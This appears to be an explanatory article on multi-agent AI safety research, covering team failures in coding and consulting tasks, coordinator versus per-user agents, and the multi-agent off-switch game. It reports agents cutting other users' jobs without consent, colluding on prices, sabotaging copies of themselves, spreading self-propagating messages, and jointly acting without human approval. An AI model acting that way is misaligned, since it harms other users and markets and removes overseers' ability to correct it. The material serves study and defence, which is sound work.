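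A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Review by separate reviewers, other coders or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system also failed to close the sepsis gap. Giving every copy the same instruction doesn't determine which one should act, as with the identical robots at a doorway.

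The study doesn't show how the gap changes with team size, because every software team had eight coders, plus a manager and, in some versions, separate reviewers. It also had no teams that mixed different models. Dividing a program into eight parts would make system-wide faults easy to miss whatever models the coders ran. Using copies could make this worse, because if one coder tends to stay within its assigned part, the other seven probably do too.

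Teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. Teams of 11 or 12 copies of Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single copy. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised their score above the single copy's. The gap between teams and single copies was smaller for most of the newer models.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

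Those teams had a common employer, whereas Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents working for different people who share a limited resource. They compared a single coordinator agent serving everyone with a team of copies that each served one person and could exchange messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | Agents per team | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
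|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 4–16 | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | 4 | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | 17–52 | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked trips together, and one person in each group made a particular request. Coordinators met these requests about twice as often as teams did. Nine of the requests involved safety, such as one to eat early because of medication.

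In the budget setting, a smaller share of agents ever did anything in larger teams, although those teams also had different jobs. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, so the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4.

Some agents also harmed other users. In the budget setting, agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, so a group's score can improve while its members treat each other worse. A test with one agent and one user can't reveal this behaviour because no one else has jobs to interfere with.

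These gaps are weaker evidence about values than the sepsis results, because a coordinator receives every request directly, while team members have to pass information on. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time when ordering. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45% when the researchers reran them without changes. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, with 47% succeeding. In the budget setting, where the problem was responsibility rather than unread messages, adding a lead helped Claude teams of every size.

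### Matching prices without talking

In the next experiment, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit and gave them all the same wholesale price. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

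Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, since perfect competition would also make all prices equal. Prices that stayed above cost would point to collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices.

Standard theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers n grows. Suppose colluding sellers share a profit of π per round. One that undercuts the rest takes all of it once, after which prices fall to cost. If a seller values next round's profit at δ times this round's, colluding pays when

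$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}\ge\pi,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\delta\ge1-\frac1n$$

The minimum discount factor (the weight sellers give to future profits) that sustains collusion is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so collusion should be harder in larger groups. Copies might collude more easily than this suggests, because a copy that considers undercutting has reason to expect the others to do the same. Anthropic doesn't compare group sizes or mixtures of models, so neither prediction has been tested.

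### When safe agents make an unsafe group

Testing one agent alone cannot reveal a price cartel, because a single seller has nobody to collude with. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues warned that groups may develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member has. Anderson argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that safety often doesn't compose, meaning that a group may lack its members' safety properties. The article followed several reported incidents in which groups of agents coordinated without permission or took part in cyberattacks.

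Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for one property, corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people stop or correct it. In their model, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It believes that the value of acting is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person tends to approve good actions and reject bad ones, but makes more mistakes the larger the number β is. The agent prefers to wait when

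$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent therefore defers when it is uncertain about the action and expects the person to judge well. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2, so a single agent waits.

Suppose there are two such agents, and their actions together are worth 3 more than the sum of their separate values. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds 4 on average. That is above the limit, so the first agent acts without approval, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both acting without approval is therefore a stable outcome, even though each agent would have waited alone. Without the bonus, both would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over whenever the combined value of the actions equals the sum of their separate values.

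The proof shows that individual safety doesn't guarantee group safety, but not how often safe agents form unsafe groups in practice. The sepsis teams show that a large failure is possible with real models, while Mythos Preview's 3-point gap in the news task shows that conduct sometimes carries over fairly well.

### Two ways for many copies to fail at once

Anderson describes two routes by which many agents could start misbehaving at about the same time. In the first, bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent. If each affected agent meets k others and passes the behaviour on with probability p, it affects on average

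$$R=kp$$

new agents. The behaviour spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured p using messages optimised to make agents adopt an idea or action and pass it on. In one experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and kept only their files afterwards. The figures imply that agents that had picked up a message from another agent passed it on in about half of their meetings, so the message would spread if each carrier met more than two others. If half of the agents ran a model that never accepted the message, each carrier would need to meet more than four. Such a mixture is realistic, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this experiment. In a group of copies, either all the agents are susceptible or none are, apart from differences in their instructions and tasks.

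The same study gives good reasons to think this risk is currently limited. In coding teams of six, harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Many messages lost their original meaning as agents repeated them. The researchers couldn't get purely conversational messages to spread through a small copy of a social network for agents, and found no very successful case on the real network.

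A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread, even after the researchers optimised messages to overcome it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded carriers to remove the message. Timing may matter, because a belief is harder to remove once it is established in a group than it is to prevent, according to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026). Anderson accepts that the risks in the study look easy to reduce but suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

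The second route does not require contact between agents. Many copies may read the same website or work in the same code repository, and something there could make all of them misbehave. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. Keeping agents apart would stop the first route but not this one, and there may be no early cases as a warning. The false market commentary described earlier, which reached every simulated trader at once, is an example. Otherwise there is little experimental evidence on common triggers, and Anderson's more serious scenarios are speculative.

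### Correcting every copy

Shared weights also have an advantage, because a developer who finds a fault in one copy can correct all of them with one change. The warning against self-spreading messages was one such change. Paliskara and colleagues made another in the clinic, where they told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions.

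Giving every agent the same correction works when they should all change their behaviour in the same way. It worked less well for the sepsis teams, whose problem was that no single coder was responsible for the whole program. It can also introduce the same mistake in every agent, as could happen with Waymo's update for dark intersections.

Whether shared weights make cooperation easier is less clear. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Every group consisted of copies, so the difference must come from the models' behaviour and not from sharing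 weights as such.

Copies may also cooperate better when something makes them different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish eight jobs only if at least six chose one option and at least two chose the other. Giving each agent a different random number varied the choices within each group, which helped nine of 24 groups finish every job, even though the overall share of agents choosing the first option hardly changed.

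### What tests of one agent can show

For some purposes, testing one copy is more informative than testing one person. If a copy reliably refuses a request, other copies with the same instructions and history will probably refuse it too. Testing one copy is much less informative about rare failures. If it behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of them. But the tester can't tell from this result whether 1,000 copies would fail about three at a time or, like the 80 robots in the earlier example, all at once on rare occasions.

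A test of one agent also can't show what happens when no agent has all the information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, while the facts that only individual agents had favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models.

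Published evaluations rarely test models in groups. Developers report their tests in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Tests labelled "multi-turn", such as those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, involve a longer conversation with one model, not several agents. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only group tests in system cards were some basic ability tests for Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, but an earlier Anthropic card also included a multi-agent search test. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes Opus directing other Claude models in that test, which also measured ability rather than conduct.

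In Vending-Bench Arena, a test made by Andon Labs, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion there. Its opponents were Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, so the contest tested a mixed group of three, not a group of copies. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more, which gave it more opportunities to collude.
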